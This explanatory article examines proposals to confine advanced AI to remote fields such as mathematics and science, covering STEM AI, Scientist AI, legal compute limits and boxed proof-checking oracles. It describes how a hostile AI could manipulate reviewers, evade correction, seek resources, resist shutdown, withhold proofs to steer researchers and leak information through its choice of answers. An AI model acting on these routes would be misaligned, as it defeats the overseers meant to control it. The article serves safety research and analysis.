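# Restricting Advanced AI to Remote Scientific Domains as a Safety Strategy

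## What it means to restrict an AI to a domain

Domain restriction is a rule or design that limits an AI system to one field of work. In AI safety, it is mainly proposed for the most capable systems, which their developers would confine to fields far from everyday human affairs, such as mathematics, basic science or space exploration, instead of deploying them throughout society. Some versions of the proposal limit what a system knows, some limit what can get out of it, and some limit only what people do with it.

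Suppose a company has trained a model that can prove new theorems. It could run the model in a closed facility with no internet connection, set it to work on number theory, and let a few mathematicians read the proofs. Or it could sell access to the same model to firms that use it to answer customers, trade shares and write software for millions of people. The model has the same abilities in both cases, but a mistaken or hostile output in the closed facility goes to a mathematician to read, while one at those firms may move money or change running code before anyone has looked at it.

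### Models, agents and proof checkers

An AI model is a program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes the model from the AI system, which is one or more models plus other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent is an AI that makes plans and carries them out over many steps with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, taking actions on the web or passing tasks to other agents. The same model can be used to answer questions on a simple web page or to run an agent with access to a company's servers.

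A specialised model handles one kind of problem. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the usual example. A general-purpose model has learned from broad data and can work in many fields. The distinction is not completely sharp, since biologists have adapted protein-structure models to other tasks, but AlphaFold can't do unrelated work such as drafting a contract.

For a long time AI was narrow by default. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) recounts how developers trained a separate model for each task, and how even language models did badly outside the task they were built for. Researchers then began training much larger models on enormous collections of text. A user could switch such a model from arithmetic to essay writing by changing the prompt, the instructions and examples in its input. A developer who wants a narrow system today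 must therefore either build it to be narrow or take a broad one and block most of its abilities.

In practice, laboratories combine specialised and general-purpose models. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes an internal general-purpose model that reworked the code of more than 30 specialised biology models in just under four weeks, making them run about four times faster on average. A research programme that looks from outside like a collection of narrow tools may have a general-purpose model operating and improving them.

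Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language that leaves no inference implicit. A proof checker is a small trusted program, such as the kernel of the Lean system, that accepts such a proof only if every step is valid. The result does not depend on whether a professor, a student or an AI wrote the proof. Acceptance shows that the theorem follows as written, but readers must still judge whether the formal statement captures the question people cared about.

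As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems are general-purpose, companies deploy them widely, and they already do research. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal system, along with a Lean version. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the physicist and science writer von Hippel (2026) recounts how Anthropic's model Claude met a challenge from his former subfield about a month after he issued it. However, OpenAI and Anthropic keep some of their models in house. Employees of both companies fear that these models are too unsafe to release, according to Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026).

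### Three places to put the restriction

Developers can restrict an AI as early as training, by limiting what it learns in the hope that it will be unable to work outside its field. The version best known among safety researchers is Evan Hubinger's STEM AI, a model trained only on science, engineering and mathematics problems. Developers already use milder forms. They filter hazardous material out of the training data, and they use machine unlearning to suppress a particular ability after the model has acquired it.

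Safety from a hostile AI is only one reason to restrict an AI to a domain. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on domain-specialised language models, gives the example of a structural engineering model that learns from validated physics simulations and cannot handle anything else. The paper treats that inability as desirable because such a model is less likely to give confident wrong answers to questions outside its field.

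An output restriction limits what a system may release without changing what it knows. In a strict version, an isolated system could release only formal proofs that a proof checker has accepted. A looser version is an oracle, an AI system that may tell people anything but can only answer questions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to writing arguments that a system is safe enough to use, includes claims that a system cannot reach the internet, cannot send commands to industrial equipment, or can run only approved tools. The guide calls these limits control-based and contrasts them with intrinsic ones, which rely on the system's inability or refusal to comply. A model that never learned to write phishing emails and one that refuses to write them may behave alike in a test, but the one that refuses still has the skill, which a training restriction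 aims to prevent.

A use restriction governs who may use a model and for what purpose, and it can leave the model and its channels unchanged. A company may accept only research institutes as customers, a contract may forbid commercial work, or a law may require a licence. Science-first use is a restriction of this kind. Its supporters would let general-purpose models do research while withholding them from wider deployment.

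Some AI companies already restrict use by field, but they block a few areas of science and allow nearly everything else. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI block requests that touch on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons risks. Smaller models usually do the screening while the main model is running, and they sometimes block legitimate scientists or let through what they should have stopped. A science-only rule would instead block nearly everything outside science, and would presumably need the existing filters as well.

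*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sorts AI systems by autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how many kinds of task they cover) and intelligence (how good they are at a task). AlphaFold is highly intelligent about proteins but is neither autonomous nor general. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. The systems that are hardest to align or control have all three properties. A training restriction lowers generality, and an output restriction lowers autonomy. A use restriction lowers neither, so the model would be as general and autonomous as before if the rule lapsed. None of the three restrictions reduces intelligence within the permitted field, which is why they appeal to people who want the discoveries.

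### What makes a domain remote

An AI system can be limited to one field and still be closely involved in human affairs. A model that only writes political advertisements, for example, is about as narrow as AlphaFold. Eric Drexler's proposal for Comprehensive AI Services, summarised by Burden et al., is a larger example. It describes many AI services, each with a bounded task and bounded resources, that together could do a wide range of work better than people. Although each service would be narrow, together they could operate throughout the entire economy.

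The field also has to be remote, which means that the work needs little knowledge of people, others can check the results without trusting the system that produced them, and people must take many steps before a result can affect the world.

Knowledge of people here means human modelling, an AI system's learned ability to represent and predict what people think, want and do. It does not include knowledge of human biology, such as how kidneys work. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, the classic statement of why human modelling might be dangerous, Kumar and Garrabrant observe that a system with accurate models of people is close in design to one that manipulates them. They also concede that avoiding human modelling is a matter of degree, since even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it.

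How well people can check an AI's work independently depends partly on what it knows about them. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an advanced AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. It returns sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments and figures. If the system knows a great deal about transit and little about its reviewers, their approval is decent evidence that the plan is good. If it has also learned what reviewers tend to approve of, their approval is weaker evidence, because the plan may have been shaped to win it. A proof checker avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules, so presentation doesn't affect the result.

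The steps people must carry out before an AI's result has a real-world effect act as obstacles. For chemistry, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) lists specialised laboratory equipment, regulated or scarce reagents and, above all, tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that chemists need to carry out a complicated procedure. Each step takes time and gives someone a chance to notice a problem and stop.

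Number theory comes closest to meeting all three conditions. It doesn't involve human psychology, a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, and most theorems are never applied outside mathematics. One exception would be a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would let anyone with a computer break encryption that much of the world still relies on.

Drug design meets some of the conditions better than others. A model can search for a molecule that fits a protein without knowing anything about what people believe or want. Checking its designs is possible but slow and expensive, because someone has to make the molecule and test it, and a laboratory test that shows the molecule attaches to its target doesn't show whether it is safe for patients. The number of human steps between a design and its use depends on what the molecule is for. A medicine has to go through manufacture,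 animal studies and clinical trials, but a poison needs no clinical trial, so a poisoner could use a model's design after considerably fewer steps than a drug company could.

Advertising meets none of these conditions. An AI working in advertising has to predict and change what people want. The advertiser can count clicks and sales, but these aren't an independent check because they come from the same people the system has been trying to influence. An automated advertisement can also reach a phone within seconds without any employee seeing it first.

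### The harms in question

Supporters of domain restriction have several different harms in mind, and a restriction that suits one may do little about another.

Loss of control here means an AI system pursuing aims that its operators did not intend and cannot correct. Other writers use the phrase more loosely. An AI policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from open sources, complained that it covers a "very wide spectrum". Read literally, it would include a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes a more useful distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, an AI system gets round or opposes human oversight, while in passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI because they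 trust it or because their competitors are doing so.

The passive kind overlaps with another harm, the displacement of human work and decision-making. Burden et al. retell Paul Christiano's scenario in which AI systems gradually take over law enforcement, logistics and the running of companies. Their developers have trained them on measurable targets, such as fewer reported crimes, that drift away from what people wanted, such as less crime. There is no particular moment when the situation becomes irreversible. *Signals in the Noise* likewise allows that people can gradually lose control through dependency, without any single event marking the loss.

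Anyone who has access to an AI and wants to do harm can deliberately misuse it, even if the AI has no faults. The best-documented cases are in computer security. For example, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025.

A dangerous discovery poses a different risk because it can outlast the system that made it. If an AI found a new toxin, the recipe would still exist after the operator switched the AI off. The concern is dual-use results, which help people do harm as well as good. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a collection of safety tests for AI models, lists acquiring and recombining dual-use knowledge in chemistry and biology among the risks of AI in science.

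The three kinds of restriction aim at these harms by different routes.

| Harm | Training restriction | Output restriction | Use restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Main aim: leave the system without the knowledge of people it would need to deceive them | Main aim: close the channels through which it could act | Keep it away from money, infrastructure and other people's software |
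| Deliberate misuse | Leave it unable to help with most harmful tasks outside its field | Let outsiders see results but never question the system | Main aim: admit only vetted users and approved projects |
| Dangerous discoveries | Leave hazardous fields out of the training | Hold results back until someone has reviewed them | Covered only if the rule also excludes hazardous fields |
| Displacement of work and decisions | Leave it unable to do most jobs | Release nothing that could stand in for most jobs | Main aim: keep it out of ordinary workplaces and public offices |

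Restricting advanced AI to science is least suited to preventing dangerous discoveries, because it assigns the most capable systems to the activity that produces them. Proposals have to address that harm separately, by choosing the permitted field carefully or by reviewing results before release. The restriction may protect clerks, programmers and officials from losing their jobs to AI, but it would not protect scientists and mathematicians who work in the permitted field.

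## Building AI that knows only science

The case for restricting what an AI learns rests on the fact that a system cannot exploit knowledge it does not have. In 2019, the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant developed this case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. They asked their colleagues to put more effort into designs that avoid human modelling. Their reasons concern how well people can check such a system and how much harm could follow if its builders make a mistake.

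### What a reviewer's approval is worth

The earlier example of an AI that designs a transit system for a new city and shows its plans to human reviewers can help show how informative their approval is. Kumar and Garrabrant give no figures, so the ones below are illustrative.

Suppose the system can produce 1,000 plans, of which 100 are good. Reviewers approve 90% of the good plans, or 90. If the system knows about transport but little about reviewers, a bad plan looks good only by luck, say 5% of the time, so reviewers also approve 45 of the 900 bad plans. Of the 135 approved plans, 90 are good, so an approved plan has a 67% chance of being good.

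Now suppose the system models its reviewers well enough that 50% of the bad plans look good to them. The reviewers approve 450 bad plans along with the 90 good ones, so only 17% of the approved plans are good (90 out of 540), even though the reviewers are as careful as before and the system is no worse at engineering.

In general, if *g* is the share of plans that are good, *a* the share of good plans that pass review and *b* the share of bad plans that pass, then

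P(good | approved) = *ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*).

Approval multiplies the odds that a plan is good by *a*/*b*. When *b* is 5%, the multiplier is 18, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 1. When *b* is 50%, the multiplier is only 1.8, and the same odds become 1 to 5. If *b* rose to equal *a*, people would learn nothing from the review.

Even if a second reviewer judged independently of the first, a plan that both approved would have only a 26% chance of being good. But the two would probably share many of the habits that the system had learned to exploit, so the chance would be even lower.

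A defender of human modelling could answer that a system which understands passengers will design better transport, so *g* should rise too. It should, but with *b* at 50%, the system would have to get about 53% of its plans right, up from 10%, just to bring an approved plan's chance of being good back to 67%. That is at least conceivable for transit, because good transit depends heavily on what people want. In algebra, knowing about people would add almost nothing to the share of correct answers, but it could still make the wrong ones more convincing. The audit argument is therefore strongest in the fields where supporters of domain restriction want to put advanced AI.

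Some of the problem remains even if the AI doesn't model humans. When reviewers catch a bad plan, developers will probably fix the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a version whose mistakes the reviewers don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They think it is a weaker pressure than human modelling because it acts only when developers change something, whereas a system that models its reviewers can shape every output to suit them. They compare a system that models its reviewers to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers. As the student's marks rise, they become a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

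### When the builders make a mistake

Developers might have a sound theory of safe AI and still implement it badly. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of an objective with the wrong sign, which makes the system minimise what it should maximise. A puzzle-solving system with this error would try to get puzzles wrong, whereas a system meant to improve human welfare would work to reduce it, with detailed knowledge of what people care about.

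A good model of human psychology would also help a faulty system avoid correction. The system could predict which loopholes its overseers would miss and how they would react if it behaved differently, which would make it easier to hide its actions or break out of a supposedly secure computer. A system that knew only chemistry would have to attempt this without those predictions.

Outsiders could also exploit an AI's knowledge of human values. If an AI accurately represents what people value and acts to protect it, a hostile party can threaten those things to get what it wants from the AI. This can happen even when the developers have got the values right. A theorem prover is much harder to blackmail because it doesn't act to protect anyone's welfare.

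The remaining worries depend on how closely a model of people resembles a person. People pursue goals, so a system that predicts them may end up containing parts that pursue goals too, possibly ones that nobody chose. Kumar and Garrabrant expect human modelling to make such agents slightly more likely. They also raise the possibility that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person could suffer.

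A science-only system has a less severe worst case, because the very worst outcomes depend on information about people, but this doesn't show that it has fewer bugs. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should either do human modelling very well or leave it out, and decide which early on. For instance, training a system in computer-generated worlds seems much less likely to teach it about people than training it on human text and video.

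### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a plan for building what he called STEM AI. Developers train a model only on abstract problems from the permitted fields. They also use transparency tools, software for examining what happens inside a model, to make sure that it isn't thinking about anything outside the subjects it is supposed to work on. They need these tools because a capable model may work out much more than its training problems contain. The developers can then use the model on problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology.

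He judged all eleven proposals by the same four criteria, and STEM AI passes none of them outright.

| Criterion | What it asks | Hubinger's verdict on STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | If the model really pursued the objective in its training, would people like the result? | Probably not. The best possible STEM problem-solver would be likely to have goals that conflict with people's |
| Inner alignment | Does training produce a model that pursues that objective, rather than some other one? | Unclear. Keeping the model's thinking inside the sandbox isn't enough |
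| Training competitiveness | Could a developer with a reasonable lead afford this method without losing the lead? | Open. It depends on how hard STEM problems are for machine learning, compared with fields such as language |
| Performance competitiveness | Would the finished system do what people want advanced AI for? | Perhaps the biggest sticking point, though it might pass if what people want is scientific and medical progress |

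STEM AI fails on outer alignment because even a model whose only goal was to solve problems would have reasons to interfere with people. Gaining computing power and staying switched on both help with almost any hard problem. Researchers call such aims convergent instrumental goals. Hubinger thinks STEM AI might still be safe in practice if developers can stop these goals from arising during training, which could be significantly easier if the system doesn't model humans.

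Hubinger's main technical concern is that a model that thinks only about its sandbox could create other models that think about things outside it. For example, a STEM AI might tackle hard engineering problems by designing and training small learning programs. Even if inspectors had confirmed that the STEM AI itself thinks only about engineering, they would not know what the learning programs had come to represent. Hubinger notes that every proposal on his list has some version of this problem. It is particularly damaging here because the safety of a STEM AI depends entirely on what it thinks about.

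He suggests either preventing mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model runs its own internal search for whatever best meets some objective, or allowing only myopic searches, in which the model picks its output by a fixed standard without considering the consequences. Both options would require transparency tools that can distinguish an internal search from ordinary calculation.

The evidence since 2020 on training competitiveness is mixed. AlphaFold shows how far a specialised model can get on a scientific problem. However, Claude, which met von Hippel's challenge in physics, is a general-purpose model that learned from human writing. STEM AI would need to be a comparable system that learned broad scientific reasoning without any of that writing, and developers don't yet have one.

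Many researchers hope to use early advanced AI to help align later, more powerful AI. Hubinger's last worry is that STEM AI could not do this even if everything else worked, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people. It is the only one of his eleven proposals with this limitation. STEM AI might therefore speed up AI development without improving our understanding of how to keep AI safe. For example, it might design better computer chips, which every other developer could then use to train larger general-purpose models.

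He offers two partial answers. STEM AI could focus on technologies that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer, although he doubts how far this would work. Or its owners could gain a large enough economic and technological lead to afford to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI. The second answer depends on the owners using their lead well, which nothing in the design of a STEM AI ensures.

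### Oversight without human models

Garrabrant returned to the subject in February 2021, in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. He suggested that an AI might do advanced STEM work without modelling people, that this might be safer, and that such an AI might be powerful enough to get humanity through the dangerous period. He thought the last claim was unlikely, but he was also pessimistic about the alternatives. He considered it probable enough that all three claims were true for the idea to deserve much more attention than it was getting.

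By then his main reason had changed. He worried less about how easily a system might slip from modelling people into manipulating them, and more about whether observers could tell the difference. With twenty years of work, he thought, researchers might learn to distinguish a model thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a model that thinks about people to help them from one that does so to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore give inspectors a rule they had some chance of enforcing.

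Shah agreed that some tasks call for much more human modelling than others, and he would like developers to favour physics and engineering over sales and marketing. But he thought that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on the task, whatever the training method. He also objected to the effect a strict ban would have on oversight.

Developers can reward a model for correct answers alone, or they can have people assess its reasoning as well. Shah wants people to assess the reasoning, because a model rewarded only for its answers might reach them in ways that nobody intended. Garrabrant pointed out that these assessments contain a lot of information about the people making them. Even a physics model could learn from them what its overseers notice, what they find convincing and, presumably, what they miss. Shah agreed, and guessed that assessing a physics model's reasoning might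 increase the human information in its training tenfold, though he admitted to making up the number. This would hardly matter for a marketing model, because its task is already about people.

So a developer who wants no human modelling has to give up close human oversight of how the model thinks. Shah would keep the oversight. He expected it to be good enough to prevent manipulation, and he rated that route more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as STEM AI. Garrabrant thought both routes were worth pursuing because they carried different risks. A closely supervised model may learn to manipulate its supervisors, while one that has to discover how to reason for itself, through something like evolution, may reason in ways that people cannot follow.

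They disagreed less about how long the protection would last. Shah thought STEM AI was less risky for a system somewhat smarter than people, because the system would need to understand its operators to turn on them successfully. He reversed that judgement for a vastly smarter system. If such a system had goals, it would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, and it could learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on STEM AI forever. He imagined using it to invent something specific, such as a way of scanning brains, that would help people solve the rest of the problem by other means.

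Even a system that nobody supervises closely would learn something about people from its work, because abstract tasks carry traces of whoever set them. From a set of physics problems, for example, a model could infer which quantities people can measure and which machines they would like to build. Kumar and Garrabrant mentioned research by Shah and others on recovering people's preferences from the state of the world around them. Experiments on narrowing models could test how much a model can piece together from such clues. Small leaks would weaken the audit argument without destroying it. If these clues raised the share of bad plans that look good from 5% to 8%, an approved plan in the earlier illustration would still be good 56% of the time.

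Garrabrant was more worried that powerful reasoning of any sort might require a system to think about agents in general, including itself, though he said he did not know whether it does. If it does, a STEM AI would have much of what it needed to deal with its operators even if it had never learned anything about humans.

### Specialised tools instead of one general system

Excluding all information about people from a model's training data is a strict demand. Most advocates of narrower AI would settle for having many specialised tools and no single system that can do everything.

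*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) develops this idea at length as Comprehensive AI Services, the proposal that Burden et al. summarise. Drexler starts from the fact that engineers produce AI through research and development, which they can increasingly automate. If one tool proposes network designs, another tests them and a third looks for faults, AI technology can improve at an accelerating rate without any single agent rewriting itself. The available services would include developing new services. A society could then get any ability it wanted from AI without building an AGI agent, which in Drexler's view would offer no compelling extra value.

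Drexler disagrees with Kumar and Garrabrant about knowledge. He maintains that developers can restrict a system to a bounded task without limiting what it knows about the world. His standard example is machine translation. A system translates better if it knows a great deal about the subjects people write about, but its task is still to turn one text into another. He also argues that models which predict human approval can make AI safer, for instance by identifying in advance plans that people would object to.

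Which of them is right depends on how developers use the approval model. Using it to filter out plans that people would hate adds a check, but training the planner to score well on it recreates the situation in which half of the bad plans look good. Drexler discusses a similar problem with AI advisers. An adviser optimised for good results has a reason to steer its clients' decisions. Developers can avoid this by optimising it to describe what would follow from each option, taking the client's choice as given. However, he concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing in the wrong way.

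He also expects AI services to bring many risks of their own. They could empower people with bad intentions, disrupt society, supply seductive and addictive products, and make it easier for someone to build a dangerous AGI agent.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a more recent version with legal limits. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, attributes the danger to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, the same three properties that the Singapore Consensus uses. He defines full AGI as a system that has all three at or above the level of highly capable people. He calls systems that lack at least one of them Tool AI, provided that people can control them. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow. An oracle can be general and very capable without being autonomous, and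 a personal assistant can be general and autonomous if it isn't especially intelligent.

Aguirre wants governments to set and enforce hard limits on computation, measured in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that chips carry out. The total computation behind any model's output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. No system had reached the cap on total computation when he wrote in March 2025. He estimates that the speed limit is roughly equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running a model at once. Developers would have to start reporting at much lower levels, either 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP per second.

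He doesn't expect these caps to prevent AGI by themselves. They serve mainly as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, AI far beyond human level. Computation is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes a worse one as researchers find more efficient methods. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most capable AI, developers could match a 10^27 FLOP system with a tenth of the computation after about two and a half years. He accepts that governments might have to lower the limits over time or replace them with rules about what systems can do.

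Liability law would do more to steer developers towards tools. A company that built a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system would be liable for any harm it caused, even if no one could show that the company was at fault. Everyone responsible for the system would share that liability, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. A company would face only ordinary negligence liability if it showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it came with strong enough guarantees of safety and control. Regulators would later add licences, with tougher requirements for more capable systems.

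Aguirre qualifies the case for narrowness. A virology specialist should face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and only answers questions, because its knowledge is dangerous. Driving seems a narrow task, but self-driving cars turned out to need extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably. Greatly increasing any one of the three properties also tends to increase the others, so a very capable and general oracle may be easy to turn into an agent. He suggests that developers might devote about half of a computing budget to general training and the rest to making the model superhuman in a few fields. Such a model would be very different from STEM AI because it would know nearly as much about people as other general-purpose models do.

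He admits that turning away from AGI will delay cures for some diseases, but argues that the world already has plenty of physicists and medical researchers, who could work much faster with good tools. He adds that people can still get any benefit unique to AGI later, once somebody knows how to build it safely. The delay mostly harms patients who would have needed those cures sooner. Such a long wait is also hard to arrange because general systems are commercially appealing.

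### Restricting agency instead of knowledge

Two projects now describe themselves in terms close to these proposals, though neither is building a STEM AI.

Microsoft AI's stated aims restrict the domains in which its systems would work. In November 2025 its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to pursue what he called humanist superintelligence, meaning systems that far outperform people on particular problems, with limits on how independently they act. Medicine was a leading example. Earlier that year, Microsoft had described a research prototype for diagnosis in which a general-purpose language model plays a panel of doctors who order tests and argue over the results. Although diagnosis is a narrow task, the restriction applies only to how the model is used and leaves its knowledge of people intact. Suleyman also listed an AI companion among the intended applications, a product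 far from any remote domain.

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025, is developing Scientist AI, a system with restricted agency. LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means of acting on the world). Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two. Despite its name, it isn't meant to know only science. Bengio writes in *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* that its model of the world might include human psychology along with the laws of physics, and one of its intended jobs is to predict what other AI agents will do.

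*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could be safe. The design centres on a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given everything in its training data. Before training, developers rewrite ordinary sources as records of who said what. If somebody posts online that an AI should never let itself be shut down, the data will record that this person wrote it, with the source and date. The predictor then has to explain why a person would write this, and is not encouraged to adopt the view itself.

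Training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that developers never reward the predictor for what happens after they release its answers. A chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them. The predictor would have no comparable way to learn which answers influence people, because its training data is fixed and its score depends only on how well it accounts for that data. This requirement is a more thorough version of Drexler's rule for advisers.

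A separate guardrail controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate the odds of a specified harm with and without it. For example, if the odds are 1 to 100 with the answer and 1 to 10,000 without it, answering would multiply the odds of harm by 100. If the operators have set the limit at 10, the system withholds the answer.

This works only if the predictor does not understate harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A serious harm would get past the guardrail only if the predictor understated the danger on many separate questions in a coordinated way. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each understatement had a one in ten chance of arising by accident, and the harm required twenty independent ones, the chance of all twenty would be 1 in 10^20.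 This calculation does not hold if something in training pushes the errors in the same direction, which is why Bengio and colleagues insist that the consequences of predictions never influence training.

The proof covers only hidden goals that arise within the predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent built around the predictor. The paper also specifies what rewriting the sources must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it, and a predictor that treated people's claims as facts would lose much of the protection.

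Scientist AI exposes a weakness in the audit argument. Bad plans look good more often when they are selected for their effect on reviewers, and human modelling makes that selection possible but does not guarantee it. If LawZero can train a system that knows about people but has no reason to win them over, the share of bad plans that look convincing need not rise. Scientist AI would also avoid Hubinger's objection to STEM AI, since Bengio wants to use it to help design safe versions of more powerful AI. But the argument from bugs still applies in full. If a flaw in training led the system to choose its outputs for their consequences after all, it would already understand people in detail, while a STEM AI with the same flaw would have much less knowledge to use against them.

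Scientist AI is still a research project. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the plain-language announcement of the safety argument, says the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale. The group plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026. The products will first be used to monitor general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini and block actions that look too dangerous, and later for scientific research.

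## Isolating AI and letting out only checked answers

Under the strictest output restrictions, the developer isolates the system, gives it a precise question and releases an answer only if something much simpler than the system has checked it. This approach does not depend on the system's goals. Nobody has yet built a STEM AI, but a company could already use this approach with one of its current general-purpose models.

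A proof checker addresses the audit problem more thoroughly than keeping the AI ignorant of people does. In the earlier formula, a correct checker reduces *b*, the share of bad answers that pass review, to zero. Every proof it accepts is valid, even if the system produces a million bad proofs for each good one and has detailed knowledge of its operators. The operators don't need to understand the proofs. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs in a bulk release of AI mathematics from OpenAI and checking their consistency without understanding any of them.

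### How a dialogue arrives at one bit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about advanced AI for decades, worked out the strictest version of this approach in a dialogue. Alice keeps proposing tighter isolation, and Bob keeps finding something a hostile and very intelligent system could still do.

Alice first proposes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that it will only do so if its developers manage to give it that goal, which is difficult to specify. He also thinks they would be giving up a lot, because an AI that could act in the world might protect people from other dangerous AIs. An oracle could write the code for such an AI, but getting safe code from it would be no easier than building the acting AI safely without it.

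Alice moves the computer to a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for sending answers to Earth, so that the system will be stuck there if its goals turn out to be wrong. Bob doubts that people can foresee everything such a system might do with its hardware and radio link. Alice then puts layers of simulation between the system and the real machine and keeps it from knowing about either. Bob points out that a person still reads the answers, and the system could manipulate that person. Even if nobody told it about humans, it might deduce a lot about them from its own code, much as a STEM AI might from its physics problems.

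Alice then limits each answer to a few bits and fixes the timing of replies so that the system can't use it to send extra information. Bob asks what anyone could do with so little. Alice suggests asking which of two policies would better help the world get safely past the dangers of AI. But shortening an answer doesn't make it more trustworthy. A hostile system would name whichever policy served its own goals, so even a one-bit answer could mislead people.

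Her last proposal, the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, takes away the AI's freedom to choose the answer. People pick a theorem in advance and write it in the language of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. The AI passes its attempted proof to a proof checker inside the box. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob accepts that this might work.

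A hostile system has less control over the one bit that leaves this box than over the bit about policies. It can give either answer when asked to compare policies, whatever the truth, but it cannot obtain a 1 for a false theorem, because no valid proof exists (assuming that the axioms are consistent and the checker has no bugs). If the theorem is true and the system has found a proof, it can submit the proof or withhold it. People can therefore rely on a 1 but learn very little from a 0, since the theorem may be false, impossible to prove from the axioms, or too hard for the system, or the system may have withheld a proof.

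Over many questions, the system can gain some influence by choosing which ones to answer. If people submit 20 theorems, all of which it can prove, it can choose among 2^20, or about a million, patterns of response. By withholding some proofs, it might steer researchers from one line of work to another. The operators can reduce this influence by fixing their list of questions in advance. They can also give the same problems to several AIs, since a strong system that fails where a weaker one succeeds is probably holding back.

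Bob's remaining complaint is that the box is useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, has a proof. When Bob asks how that would save the world, she answers that the box could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. He regards this as one more contribution to a big pool of worthwhile work. He estimates that MIRI's own mathematical research would be only a week or a month ahead if it had always had the box, because most of the work lay in thinking up the right theorems. If Alice lets the AI suggest theorems, its output becomes rich enough to be dangerous again. A framework it suggested for building AI could contain a hidden flaw that served the boxed AI's own purposes.

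Bob is asking for something that would end the danger from AI, but a mathematician who only wanted reliable theorems could accept much less.

### Other problems with checkable answers

A later proposal tries to get more useful answers from an isolated AI without giving it more freedom. It relies on the fact that many problems outside pure mathematics also have answers that are easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that they are 83 and 97 with one multiplication. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions where every yes answer has a certificate, such as the two factors, that a computer can check in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a timetable without clashes and designing a circuit that meets a formal specification are both problems of this type.

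If the operators want the certificate itself, and not just confirmation that one exists, the system can choose which one to give them. If a timetabling problem has 1,024 valid solutions, that choice can carry 10 bits of information. The operators can remove the choice by asking for one particular solution, such as the shortest, with ties broken alphabetically. But the checker then has to confirm that no other solution is shorter, or equally short and alphabetically earlier, and there may be no certificate of this that it can check quickly.

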